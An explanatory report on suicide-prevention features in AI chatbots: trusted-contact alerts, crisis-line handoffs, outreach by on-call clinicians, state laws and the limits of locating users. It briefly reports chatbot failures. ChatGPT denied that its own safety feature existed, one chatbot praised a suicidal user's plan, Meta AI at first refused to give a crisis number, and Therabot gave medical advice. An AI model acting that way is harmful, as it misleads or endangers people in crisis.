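Trusted Contact grew out of a feature for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes how a parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts by invitation. The parent then receives alerts unless they opt out. In July 2026, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) announced similar alerts for conversations with Meta AI, starting in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta already sent parents alerts about teenagers' searches on Instagram, a feature that PBS News' *Instagram says it will notify parents* (2026) had reported in February.

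| Feature | Who receives the alert | What triggers it | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | One adult chosen by the user | Talk of suicide that signals a serious safety concern | Yes |
| ChatGPT parental alerts | Parents with a linked account | Signs of acute distress | Yes |
| Meta AI alerts | Parents who use Instagram's supervision tools | A chat that suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm | Yes, for every flag |
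| Instagram search alerts | Parents who use Instagram's supervision tools | Repeated searches about suicide or self-harm | Not described |

Both companies accept some false alarms. Meta alerts the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, and OpenAI considers it better to alert a parent than to stay silent. In a safe home, a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than an awkward talk. It could do far more harm if the parent is violent, or if the teenager was writing about a sexuality or a relationship that the parent would punish. Even if the alert doesn't reveal the subject, an angry parent can demand to see the phone.

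Clinicians using the SPI would try to leave such a parent off the plan. Neither company describes a way for the teenager to name an aunt or a school counsellor instead. Parents are still a reasonable default, because they usually live with the teenager and can act quickly. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety group ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts because he thinks parents need to know about a possible risk, even though teenagers have a right to privacy. Also alerting a second adult the teenager chooses would keep parents informed and give the teenager some protection when the parent is the problem.

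The alerts also reach only families who have set them up. A teenager can unlink a ChatGPT account, although OpenAI then tells the parent.

### A feature few people hear about

Adults have to find Trusted Contact in the settings menu. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked whether ChatGPT tells users about the feature. She, her editor and several other existing users had never seen a notice about it. A colleague, Megan Lim, then opened a new account, and the sign-up process did not mention it either. When Lim asked about the feature in voice mode, the chatbot replied that she might be thinking of another app. It did not confirm that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted.

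This was an informal test with a handful of people, so it shows little about how often ChatGPT makes this mistake. But OpenAI tells users on its help page to ask ChatGPT about their trusted contact, so the wrong answer could discourage someone who was following the instructions. A company can fix this fairly easily by giving the model an accurate description of its safety features.

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that Trusted Contact was not available in voice mode but that the company was working on it. Her statement could mean that users can't set it up by voice, or that spoken conversations never lead to an alert. The second would be much more serious, because users who had signed up could reasonably expect protection whether they typed or spoke.

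Raila also said that when a typed conversation shows suicidal thoughts and significant distress, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact. That is a poor time to start, because the user has to choose someone, enter their details and wait up to a week for them to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally the company would offer the feature to all users before any emergency. A short prompt at sign-up, like the emergency contact field on a doctor's form, would do this without singling anyone out.

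### The fear of being a burden

Many suicidal people would hesitate to name a contact even if they knew about the feature. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Someone who believes this would see naming a friend as imposing on them. Lockman doubts that a chatbot can help a person overcome this reluctance, or replace a trained clinician in working out whom to name. She still sees the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

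*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 people who had recently had mental health problems and had sought emotional support from a chatbot. Most were already in treatment. The most common reason participants gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others, so a lack of services doesn't explain most of this use. Participants at higher clinical risk were also less keen on having the chatbot escalate a crisis. People who confide mainly in friends might answer differently, but among chatbot users, those who most need a trusted contact may be the least likely to add one.

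Psychologist Ursula Whiteside is more hopeful. She runs Now Matters Now, a nonprofit whose peer support groups include people who have survived suicide attempts. In focus groups earlier in 2026, members said they would like to choose a trusted contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside tried OpenAI's version and found the steps simple, but thought they might be harder for someone very upset. She expects it to suit people like her group members, who already know how much company can help in a crisis. Lockman is mainly concerned about people who have never told anyone, so both are probably right.

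Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she was living with her parents, seeing a therapist and close to her best friend, but none of them knew how serious her condition was. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as her therapist. It urged her to get professional help, gave her the 988 number and suggested a safety plan with a list of emergency contacts. Her best friend found the conversations months after her death.

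Rottenberg had people to put on that list, including her father, a psychologist who studies depression. Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, thought ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. It could also have told her that many people in her position had eventually found someone they could trust, and helped her work out how to begin. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have learned more about her distress, though nobody can know that. Trusted Contact did not exist then, and Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts so thoroughly that she might not have signed up for it.

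### An hour's review in a short crisis

Some crises develop faster than OpenAI can review them. *Emergency Room Validation of the Revised Suicide Trigger Scale (STS-3)* cites research by Deisenhammer and colleagues in which the time from the first suicidal thought to an attempt was as short as ten minutes. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 people, or 80 per cent of those interviewed after an attempt, described the decision as sudden. Both findings depend on people's memories, and the second study was small. But if a crisis peaks within minutes, an alert sent 50 minutes later will arrive after the peak.

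The hour is also a target, and it covers only the review. The contact then has to see the message and reach the user. Suppose a contact has a 60 per cent chance of seeing an alert within half an hour. With a single contact, which is all ChatGPT allows, 40 per cent of alerts would go unseen in that time. The divorced father's safety plan listed two people at Step 4. If two contacts' chances were independent, both would miss an alert only 16 per cent of the time, though at three in the morning both are likely to be asleep.

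An hour's delay matters much less for someone who has been discussing suicide with a chatbot for weeks. The alert may be a friend's first sign that anything is wrong, and a call that evening could still help a lot. Trusted Contact therefore suits slow crises better than sudden ones. OpenAI states that the feature is not an emergency service, and a chatbot should say so plainly when a user is in immediate danger, so that nobody waits for a friend to call.

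### Consent given on a better day

A patient using a paper plan decides during the crisis whether to call the person at Step 4. A ChatGPT user makes much of that decision in advance, because OpenAI may contact the person even if the user no longer wants it to. This is the feature's main attraction for people who know they go silent in a crisis. OpenAI says it notifies the user before sending the alert, but it does not mention a button to stop it. The user can remove the contact at any time, though OpenAI does not explain whether this would halt a review already under way. OpenAI should either make removal halt the review or tell users beforehand that it won't.

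A choice made on a good day can also go out of date quickly. O'Connor and colleagues telephoned patients for about four weeks after a hospital visit. Nearly half of the 78 who had made safety plans changed something during the calls. The list of people to contact for support was one of the two parts changed most often, with 18 changes. A few months before his suicide attempt, the divorced father might well have named his girlfriend, but arguments with her later became one of his warning signs. Alerting her on the night of an argument could have led to another argument.

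ChatGPT makes such changes awkward. Even to correct a phone number, the user has to remove the contact and add them again, and the feature stays inactive until the contact accepts a new invitation. The removed contact also receives a notice, which may discourage the user from removing a former partner. A better system would ask the user every month or two whether the contact is still the right person, and let them choose a replacement without notifying the old contact.

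Someone who accepts an invitation to be a trusted contact may still be unsafe for the user. *AI’s Next Safety Test*, from the Australian think tank Per Capita, points out that recent chatbot safeguards do little for people whose danger comes from those around them, such as victims of domestic violence. A controlling partner could insist on being the trusted contact and would gladly accept. Before saving a name, ChatGPT could ask in private whether the user ever feels afraid of that person. A clinician would want to know this too, though asking would not catch every case.

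An invitation the contact doesn't accept could also add to the user's stress, Wilcox warned. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, the user learns only that the person is unable to take the role at this time, which might mean that they missed the message. This wording softens the refusal a little, but the user may still assume the worst, so it is much better to ask the person before sending the invitation.

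Wilcox also noted that a user can avoid the feature by opening a second account with no trusted contact. Some users will lose its protection unintentionally, because OpenAI does not enable it in workplace and university accounts. For example, a student who adds a trusted contact to a personal account will not have one when confiding in ChatGPT through a university account. The contact also does not carry over to another company's chatbot.

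### No outcome data yet

Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published evidence on whether these alerts reduce suicide attempts. In August 2026 OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact, but gave no figures on how many people had signed up or how often it was used. Wilcox called the feature "kind of a small step in the right direction". The American Psychological Association's chief executive, Arthur Evans, endorsed the idea of choosing a trusted person in advance, but he did so in OpenAI's announcement, and his organisation had worked with the company on the feature.

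Simply comparing people with and without a trusted contact would be misleading, because those who sign up are already more willing to involve others. OpenAI could instead show a sign-up prompt to a random half of users and compare everyone in the two halves. But if the prompt led only 5 per cent of at-risk users to add a contact, and alerts cut suicidal behaviour by a fifth among them, the difference between the halves would be tiny. On the assumptions used earlier for a trial of a chatbot's safety plan, detecting it would take about 2.8 million at-risk users in each group, compared with 6,300 if everyone shown the prompt received that benefit.

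OpenAI could learn something sooner by asking contacts whether they reached the user and how long it took. A few weeks later, it could also ask users whether the alert helped or damaged their relationship with the contact, and whether they have since stopped telling ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts.

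## Referral to a crisis line and what makes a handoff warm

Step 5 of the safety plan lists professionals and crisis services a person can contact when no friend is available to help. Most chatbots already do part of this step by giving a crisis number, but they rarely find out whether the user will call or whether anyone answered.

### Filling in Step 5

In the clinic, the patient can rank the Step 5 contacts by preference, and Stanley and Brown also have the clinician ask what the patient expects to happen on the call. A chatbot can ask about both, as well as whether the user has called a crisis line before and how it went. It can also suggest a text service to someone who can't talk without a flatmate overhearing.

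A chatbot should ask about the user's own clinician before offering a national number. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied Sona, a mental health chatbot with clinicians on call. In the second part of the study, clinicians reached 73 users after an alert, and 60 per cent of those users said they already had mental health support. Someone who knows the user's history may be a better first contact than a stranger, at least during office hours.

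The chatbot also has to be honest about what a crisis line might do. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) write in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. Crisis lines do sometimes call the police when they judge that the danger is imminent. One chatbot reply reproduced in the primer describes the services only as "free, confidential, and available 24/7". A user who later finds a police officer at the door may not trust a crisis line or a chatbot again. A better reply would say that most calls end without anyone being sent, that there are exceptions, and that the user can ask about them at the start of the call.

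### Five grades of handoff

A company can connect a user to a crisis service in several ways, and each one asks something different of the product, the user and the service:

| Grade | What the product needs | What the user has to do | What the receiving service has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the text | A correct, current number | Leave the chat, dial and explain everything | Answer |
| Button | A link that starts a call, text or chat | Tap it and explain everything | Answer on that channel |
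| Live transfer | A connection agreed with the service | Agree to the transfer | Accept contacts from the chatbot and have someone free |
| Transfer with a summary and a helper who stays | The same connection, a summary the user has approved, and a chat that continues until someone answers | Agree, and correct the summary | Read the summary and confirm that a counsellor has taken over |
| Clinician on call | Paid staff, an alert system and the user's contact details | Give those details in advance and respond | Nothing at first, since the company's own staff respond |

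Crisis line numbers and contact buttons are referrals, and a company can add them without anyone's permission. With a live transfer, the user doesn't have to dial but still has to explain the situation. A transfer fully meets the definition of a warm handoff only if it includes a summary and a helper who stays with the user. A company can provide something similar with an on-call clinician, but it then has to run a small crisis service of its own.

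There is some evidence that warmth matters. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a 2023 study by Anand and Desai in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The adolescents attended a children's clinic with mental health services on site, so a doctor could introduce them to the next clinician in person. The finding is a correlation, and families who accept an introduction on the spot may already have been more interested in treatment. The study supports the use of warm handoffs in general, but it didn't test how well a transfer from a chatbot would work.

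Even without an agreement with a crisis line, a chatbot can provide part of a warm handoff by staying with the user while the phone rings, asking whether anyone picked up, and suggesting the next contact on the plan if nobody did. A human helper with other patients waiting may not have time for this, but a chatbot does.

### How many people contact the line

The best figure on whether people follow a referral to a crisis line comes from a website rather than a chatbot. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Seventy per cent score high, but fewer than 10 per cent go on to the page about contacting the helpline. These people had already found the helpline's website, and even those who open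 the contact page may not call. Chatbot users who were not looking for a helpline might be even less likely to contact one.

Insel knows of only one study of whether people use a crisis line after an app or a chat shows it to them. About a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody verified how many called, and Insel thinks the number was probably far lower. He also says there is little evidence that showing people the 988 number is effective, although it has become the standard safe response.

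A user's stated intention to call a crisis line is a poor guide to whether they will get through to one. Saying "yes, I'll call" takes little effort and is the easiest way to end an awkward exchange. The urge to call may fade along with the crisis, or the user may call but hang up while waiting for an answer. People who answer a follow-up question have also stayed in the app long enough to see it, so they may be more cooperative than those who left.

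Companies could measure much better whether their referrals connect users with a counsellor. They can already count how many users see a crisis line button and how many tap it. A company that publishes only the number who see the button doesn't show whether anyone used it. If a crisis line gave each chatbot its own link or number, the line could also count how many people who used it reached a counsellor, without telling the company who they were.

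Referrals from trained people often fail too. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of crisis services, describes telephone interviews with 376 people who had called the American lifeline. Of the suicidal or crisis callers it had referred to mental health care, 44 per cent used that care. Those with health insurance or already in treatment were more likely to do so, while others cited cost, practical obstacles or their own attitudes to treatment. These callers had already been willing to phone for help and had talked to a counsellor, so a chatbot that got 44 per cent of its users to call would be doing very well.

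Getting through to the lifeline seems to help. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* cites a study of 1,085 suicidal callers whose distress and hopelessness fell significantly between the start and end of the call. Some would have calmed down anyway, but the result at least suggests that a completed call is worth aiming for.

### Exercises that address reluctance

If fear or a misunderstanding stops people from calling a crisis line, addressing it before giving the number might help. Koko, the nonprofit behind the safety plan that Claude's crisis banner links to, tested this idea with Harvard researchers. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes the trial, which used software to identify Koko users in crisis and gave some of them a short automated exercise on common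 misconceptions about crisis services. Use of those services was 23 per cent higher in the group that got the exercise.

That is a relative increase, so if 10 in every 100 users would have contacted a service without the exercise, about 12 would with it. This is a good result for a few automated messages, but the trial relied on users' own reports, which, like any other unverified answers, may be inaccurate.

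The Dutch trial used a stricter main outcome, which Van der Burgt and colleagues' 2023 protocol sets as use of a direct link to the helpline. People with severe suicidal thoughts chose what was putting them off contacting the helpline and got a short message about it, while a comparison group got general advice. About a third of each group used the link, with no significant difference between them. The tailored-message group did rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, so the trial would have reported a success if it had measured only intention.

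The two trials don't directly contradict each other, since the exercises, the people and the measures all differed. But the Dutch result suggests that a single tailored message isn't enough. The direct link may have mattered more. A third of the people who finished the trial used it, whereas fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers reached the contact page. People who finish a trial are more motivated than most, so the link can't explain the whole difference, but showing it takes little effort and is probably worth doing.

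A chatbot can go further than a prepared message because the user can reply. Crisis services train volunteers in Question, Persuade, Refer, and an ordinary chatbot referral leaves out the persuasion. If a user says their problems aren't serious enough for a crisis line, the chatbot can explain that people call for many reasons, ask whether that was the only worry, and then offer the button. No trial seems to have tested whether this conversation leads to more verified calls than the button alone.

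### The test of 29 chatbots

In August 2025, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski published a test of 29 chatbots, made up of 24 mental health chatbots and five general-purpose ones, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They sent each chatbot the same series of messages, based on the Columbia scale, from a simulated user whose suicide risk gradually rose. They rated the replies against preset criteria, including whether the chatbot could provide emergency contact information. They rated a chatbot marginal if it met only a relaxed version of the criteria, and inadequate if it did worse.

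None of the 29 chatbots was adequate; 15 were marginal and 14 were inadequate. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) reports that 23 chatbots suggested emergency care, but 18 of them first gave numbers for a different country. One responded to "I think I will do it" by praising the user's determination and asking to hear more about the plan.

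The headline result therefore combines very different failures. If a chatbot urges the user to get help but gives a foreign number, it has recognized the risk, and a better directory of crisis lines would fix the problem. A better directory would not fix a chatbot that congratulates a suicidal user, because it failed to recognize the risk at all.

The result also no longer describes current chatbots. By September 2026, all 17 chatbots in a large audit referred users who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Axios reports that leading models are now far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly. The 2025 test still shows that a chatbot can recommend help but give the user a number that doesn't work.

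### Rating crisis support in apps

*Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, published in June 2026, looks more closely at whether users can find and use the help an app offers. It awards up to 65 points across seven areas:

- coverage of different crises, including safety planning tools (24 points)
- hotlines and emergency services (13)
- ease of access (12)
- clear content (6)
- location and language (4)
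- support for assistive technology such as screen readers (3)
- telling users about the crisis features in advance (3)

Three clinical psychologists used it to rate six iPhone apps in December 2025 and January 2026. Their ratings agreed closely, and none of the apps reached the "good" range, which starts at 41 points.

| App | Total, out of 65 | Hotlines and emergency services, out of 13 | Rating by the framework's thresholds |
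|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa | 40.3 | 6.0 | Adequate |
| Flourish | 29.3 | 2.3 | Adequate |
| Ash | 25.0 | 5.0 | Poor |
| Earkick | 23.0 | 3.3 | Poor |
| Youper | 19.0 | 3.0 | Poor |
| Replika | 13.0 | 2.0 | Inadequate |

The paper's text calls Flourish "poor", but Flourish's score falls in the "adequate" range. One author, who was also a rater, works for Elomia Health, which makes a competing chatbot.

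Youper gave its hotlines as shortened web links that users could neither tap nor copy, so a person in crisis would have had to type them out. One link that did work led to Wikipedia's list of crisis lines. Wysa offered one-tap calling and took users to crisis material in two taps, but its list of supportive people had no space for telephone numbers. Ash sent users to an outside directory, Find a Helpline, which shows which services are currently open. This was the only way any of the six apps showed opening hours, though it fails if the directory is down.

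None of the six apps made crisis resources available offline, and all relied on the chat to bring them up. A user who can't describe the crisis, or whose words the software misinterprets, may never see them. A permanent "get help now" button on the main screen would avoid this and take very little work to build.

The reassuring audit of Ash's conversations checked only whether crisis resources appeared, while the psychologists also judged what a user could do with them, so the audit doesn't contradict Ash's low score here. Neither study followed users to see whether they reached a counsellor.

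### Therabot's care team

Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* describes how Therabot, a mental health chatbot developed at Dartmouth, handled possible crises. When the software detected one, a flashing button let the user call 911, call 988 or text Crisis Text Line directly. At the same time, a member of the care team called or texted the user to assess the risk and, if necessary, connect them to more intensive care. Therabot kept talking to the user throughout.

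It kept talking even if the user ignored the button and didn't answer the care team. Nicholas Jacobson, who led its development, told Hepburn he would much rather people kept using something they were already willing to engage with. Pichowicz, by contrast, told Science in Poland that in such moments a chatbot should say plainly that it cannot help and that the user must seek professional help immediately. A chatbot can admit that it isn't a crisis service and keep talking, which seems safer than leaving someone alone with a number they have already refused to call.

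According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts. They also corrected inappropriate replies from the chatbot, Therabot, 13 times, such as when it gave medical advice. The trial gave Therabot to 106 people, so there was roughly one safety intervention for every seven participants, although some people may have needed more than one. A small research team can manage that many, but at the same rate, a service with a million similar users would need more than 140,000 over the same period.

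### Sona's clinicians on call

The Sona study gives a better idea of what happens when clinicians try to reach users. In April 2026, clinicians received an alert whenever a user completing a depression questionnaire reported any recent thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. In July, the study had a new group of users, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. A language model also read each of their conversations after it ended and could alert the clinicians.

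| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users screened | 624 | 650 |
| Clinical cover | Weekdays, 8 am to 7.30 pm | Day and night, five days a week |
| How clinicians tried to reach users | Telephone, then email | Telephone, text message and email |
| Users with an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| Median time to the first attempt | 5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Users reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

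Clinicians began every contact attempt within an hour, but more than half of the users never responded, so speed was not the main problem. Adding text messages probably helped, since 28 of the 98 successful contacts in July came that way. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the July users had a month to trigger further alerts, which gave clinicians more chances to reach them.

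A user who did not respond to outreach could still be at risk. One user ignored calls, emails and texts after a first alert. A month later, the same user triggered another alert, replied by text, and disclosed current suicidal thoughts with a concrete plan. No other assessment in the July group found current suicidal thoughts.

In April, 48 of the 56 users who didn't answer the clinicians' phone calls had at least one more conversation with Sona, and 24 of them had six or more. Since these users were still willing to type in the app, an obvious next step is to let the clinician join the chat, with Sona introducing the clinician by name and explaining why they are there. Glasner and colleagues did not try this.

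Warning users properly should also help. Seven people who had triggered alerts were interviewed, and several said the call surprised them, even though they remembered being told it might happen. One suggested putting the warning on a separate page at sign-up instead of in a line in the terms of service. Another was uneasy about giving an emergency contact's number to an unexpected caller. They generally appreciated the contact, but they were a small group of paid volunteers, and people who resented the call were less likely to give an interview.

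Clinicians did not cover weekends. Sona gave the questionnaire when clinicians were on duty, so only 1 per cent of questionnaire alerts arrived at weekends, compared with 16 per cent of alerts from conversations. A company can't schedule when people disclose suicidal thoughts, so five-day cover leaves out a predictable share of users.

### Why crisis lines do not take over the chat

As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that passed self-harm cases directly to human support. In March, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined Crisis Text Line and other mental health organisations at a Partnership on AI workshop, where participants described the warm handoff as a core and largely unsolved design problem. Since then, no crisis line appears to have published terms for accepting a live transfer or a written summary from a chatbot.

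One obstacle is the capacity of crisis lines. In 2020, before 988 existed, the American lifeline could answer only about 30 per cent of incoming chats and 56 per cent of texts. Crisis lines have expanded since, but if one in ten of the roughly 1.35 million ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning or intent contacted one each week, that would be 135,000 weekly contacts worldwide from a single product. Most automated alarms are false, so a chatbot that transferred people without asking would also fill the queue with users who never wanted a counsellor. A chatbot should offer a transfer only after asking about suicidal thoughts, and make one only if the user agrees.

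A user who agrees to a transfer hasn't necessarily agreed to share the whole chat. They might be happy to talk to a counsellor but not want the counsellor to read about an affair or a criminal charge they mentioned earlier. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that current chatbots lack consent mechanisms suited to sensitive health information. The simplest mechanism would show the user a short summary, let them delete anything, and send nothing until they approve it.

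The two sides would also need common standards for what a summary contains, who is responsible for the user while they wait, and what the chatbot does if the connection drops. Even Sona's system cannot yet exchange data with outside health records in the standard formats. Crisis counsellors would have good reason to be wary of these summaries, because one that wrongly described someone as safe could lead them to skip a question they would otherwise have asked. They should check the person's immediate safety themselves, whatever the summary contains.

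Until such agreements exist, the user can carry the summary. A chatbot could help the football fan from the earlier example to write a first message to a text line:

> I've had thoughts of suicide since about nine, after my ex rang. I can stay safe for now. I've tried the radio and a shower, and I'm on my own tonight. I'd like to text, not talk.

He can change it, copy it and send it himself. The crisis line doesn't have to agree to anything, and the AI company shares no data. He also avoids having to start over, which is one of the main purposes of a warm handoff. The chatbot can then keep talking with him until a counsellor replies.

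### What California and New York require

California and New York regulate companion chatbots, broadly AI systems that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Whether a general-purpose chatbot counts depends on how it behaves and how a court reads the definitions.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, bars companies from running a companion chatbot in the state without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the company must publish details of the protocol online. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to show a similar notice that refers the user to a service such as 988.

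Both laws require a company to refer the user, but neither requires it to connect the call, pass on a summary, stay with the user or find out whether anyone answered. Showing a crisis line's number in text, the lowest grade of handoff, can satisfy the referral requirement in either state.

From July 2027, California will also require companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referral notices they issued. That figure will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if more users are in danger, if detection improves, or if a badly tuned classifier shows notices to people who aren't at risk. If companies also had to report how many users tapped the link and how many reached a counsellor, the state could tell whether the referrals were working.

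## Unknown identity and location, and sending emergency help

A handoff to a crisis line needs the user's cooperation. When a patient at imminent risk can't or won't cooperate, a clinician can call emergency services and tell them who needs help and where. An AI company could make the same call, but it often has no reliable name or address to give.

### What a caller can tell the dispatcher

| What responders need | What a clinician usually has | What a chatbot company may have | How the company's information can mislead |
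|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The name on the medical record | An account name, an email address or the name on a payment card | The user can invent the first two, and the card may be a parent's |
| Present location | A home address and what the patient says | A billing address, an estimate from the internet connection and what the user says | The user may be away from home, and the estimate is rough |
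| Callback number | A number on file | A number, if the user gave one | It may be out of date |
| History | Diagnoses, medication and past attempts | Earlier chats | They may include fiction or another person's messages |
| Next of kin | A named relative | A trusted contact or linked parent, if the user set one up | Many users have neither |

A patient on a video call may not be at the address in the clinician's records, so clinicians who work remotely usually ask at the start of a session where the patient is. A chatbot can ask too, and the user's answer is the best location information the company is likely to get.

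Someone could also easily type a suicide threat under another person's name and address to send police to that person's door, a form of harassment known as swatting. A clinician who has met the patient is much harder to fool this way.

Ordinary use can also hide a user's identity or location. If a family shares one tablet and one account, the company can't tell whether the parent who pays or a teenager is typing. Someone who uses a chatbot without signing in gives the company no name, email address or payment card, only a connection and the text of the chat. A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server somewhere else, can make that connection suggest the wrong location.

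According to Glasner and colleagues, Sona's users were all employed, insured residents of the United States. Its clinicians still reached fewer than half of the users they tried to contact. Anonymous users would probably be harder to reach.

### How a network address becomes a place

Every device connects to the internet through an IP address, a number that other computers use to send it replies. MaxMind's *IP geolocation accuracy* explains that the country is usually easy to work out because regional registries assign large blocks of these addresses to internet providers. Companies such as MaxMind divide the blocks into smaller ranges and record one predicted location for each. To estimate a user's location, a chatbot company looks up the range that contains the user's address. Everyone in that range appears to be in the same place, even if they live 100 kilometres apart.

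MaxMind publishes estimates of its own accuracy in *Geolocation accuracy* and, country by country, in *GeoIP® accuracy comparison for locations worldwide*:

| Level | Share of addresses placed correctly | What a chatbot could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 99.8% | Choose a national helpline |
| US state | About 80% | Suggest a state service, after checking with the user |
| Within 50 km, United States | 62% to 66% | Suggest local services, after checking with the user |
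| Within 50 km, United Kingdom | 70% | The same |
| Within 50 km, Italy | 42% | Very little |
| Street address | Never | Nothing |

A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 7,900 square kilometres, roughly five times the area of Greater London. An ambulance crew cannot find someone from a city-level result alone, even if it is correct.

Independent testing supports the general picture but shows much larger errors for mobile phones than for home broadband. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four databases against 37,302 observations from known locations in 175 countries. The databases placed fewer than 1 per cent of these in the wrong country. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed networks, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile networks. Mobile carriers often pass the traffic of many phones through shared equipment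 that serves a large region, so the address reveals little about where any one phone is.

Estimates were also much less accurate in Africa, where 66 to 72 per cent were off by more than 100 kilometres, compared with 9 to 20 per cent in Europe. Nabi and colleagues left out addresses that appeared at more than one site, to remove VPNs and shared connections, so a chatbot's users may be harder to locate than these figures suggest. MaxMind gives an "accuracy radius" with each estimate, but just over half of the true locations fell outside it, so a company should not use it to define a search area.

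Country-level errors are rare but still affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. If 0.2 per cent of the roughly 1.35 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent were placed in the wrong country, about 2,700 people a week could see the wrong helpline. The errors also cluster; Nabi and colleagues found 167 satellite connections in Fiji that two of the databases placed in the United States. A chatbot should therefore show which country it has assumed and let the user change it with one tap.

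APNIC's *Where are you?* (2025) puts the accuracy of a phone's satellite positioning at about five metres when the phone has a good view of the sky. An app can read that position only if the user gives permission, but in a crisis it would be far more useful than any lookup. It still wouldn't identify the right flat in a tower block.

### Helplines for the wrong country

Chatbots have given people foreign helplines even when the company could tell which country they were in. For *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (The Verge, December 2025), Hart told several chatbots that he was thinking of hurting himself and wanted a crisis number. He was in London at the time. ChatGPT and Gemini immediately gave him British services. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek pointed him to American lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI at first refused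 to answer, then gave him resources for Florida. Meta attributed this to a technical fault that it had since fixed.

When Hart asked directly, the chatbots from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could all identify his location, so Claude and Meta AI had this information available but it didn't determine which number they showed. Hart also found that ChatGPT and Gemini changed their numbers to match whatever country he set on a VPN. He counted this as a success, and it does show that the lookup works. However, a Londoner whose VPN is set to New York would get a useless number.

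*Between Help and Harm* (2025) tested five models outside the products built on them, sending a set of messages with no other information, and the models commonly replied with American helplines. A model cannot determine the user's country from such messages alone, so it should ask. Experts who spoke to Hart also preferred that it ask at the outset rather than after giving a wrong number, and someone in acute distress may give up after one number fails.

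Many companies now leave the choice of helpline to a specialist. Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that ThroughLine, a small New Zealand firm, maintains a constantly checked list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. ChatGPT uses this list to choose services by location, according to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, and OpenAI doesn't share conversations with the services it lists. ThroughLine's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that its public directory, Find A Helpline, collects IP addresses and city-level locations but anonymises them before storing them. These arrangements provide enough information to choose a helpline and protect people who want to stay anonymous, but they also mean that nobody involved can send an ambulance.

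### How 988 and 911 locate people

American telephone networks treat calls to 911 and 988 very differently. A 911 centre has to send someone, so the caller's exact position matters. The 988 line mostly offers conversation and local referrals, for which the general area is enough.

For years, 988 routed people by the area code of their phone number or, as Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) notes, by IP address. A student from Ohio at college in Oregon could easily reach a counsellor in Ohio. By July 2025 most 988 calls were routed by the phone's general location instead, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2025) ordered carriers to do the same for texts, giving national carriers 18 months and smaller ones 36. Carriers must share only enough location detail to identify the community a text came from. For calls, they may not even reveal which mobile mast picked up the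 signal.

The FCC's *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024) requires mobile carriers to use precise location to choose the right call centre. Rules from 2015 also require them to supply either an address that responders can go to or a position accurate to within 50 metres for a set share of calls, which increased over several years. The FCC's *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* also requires height to be accurate to within 3 metres for 80 per cent of indoor calls from phones that can measure it.

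This precision comes only with a call from the person's own phone. If an AI company rings 911 on a user's behalf, the dispatcher receives the company's location. A 988 counsellor has a similar problem. The line can't transfer a call directly to 911, so the counsellor has to relay the details by voice, according to a guide for 911 dispatchers that Naylor Network published when 988 launched. A chatbot can therefore best help someone in immediate danger by offering a button that dials the local emergency number from their own phone.

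### When crisis lines send emergency services

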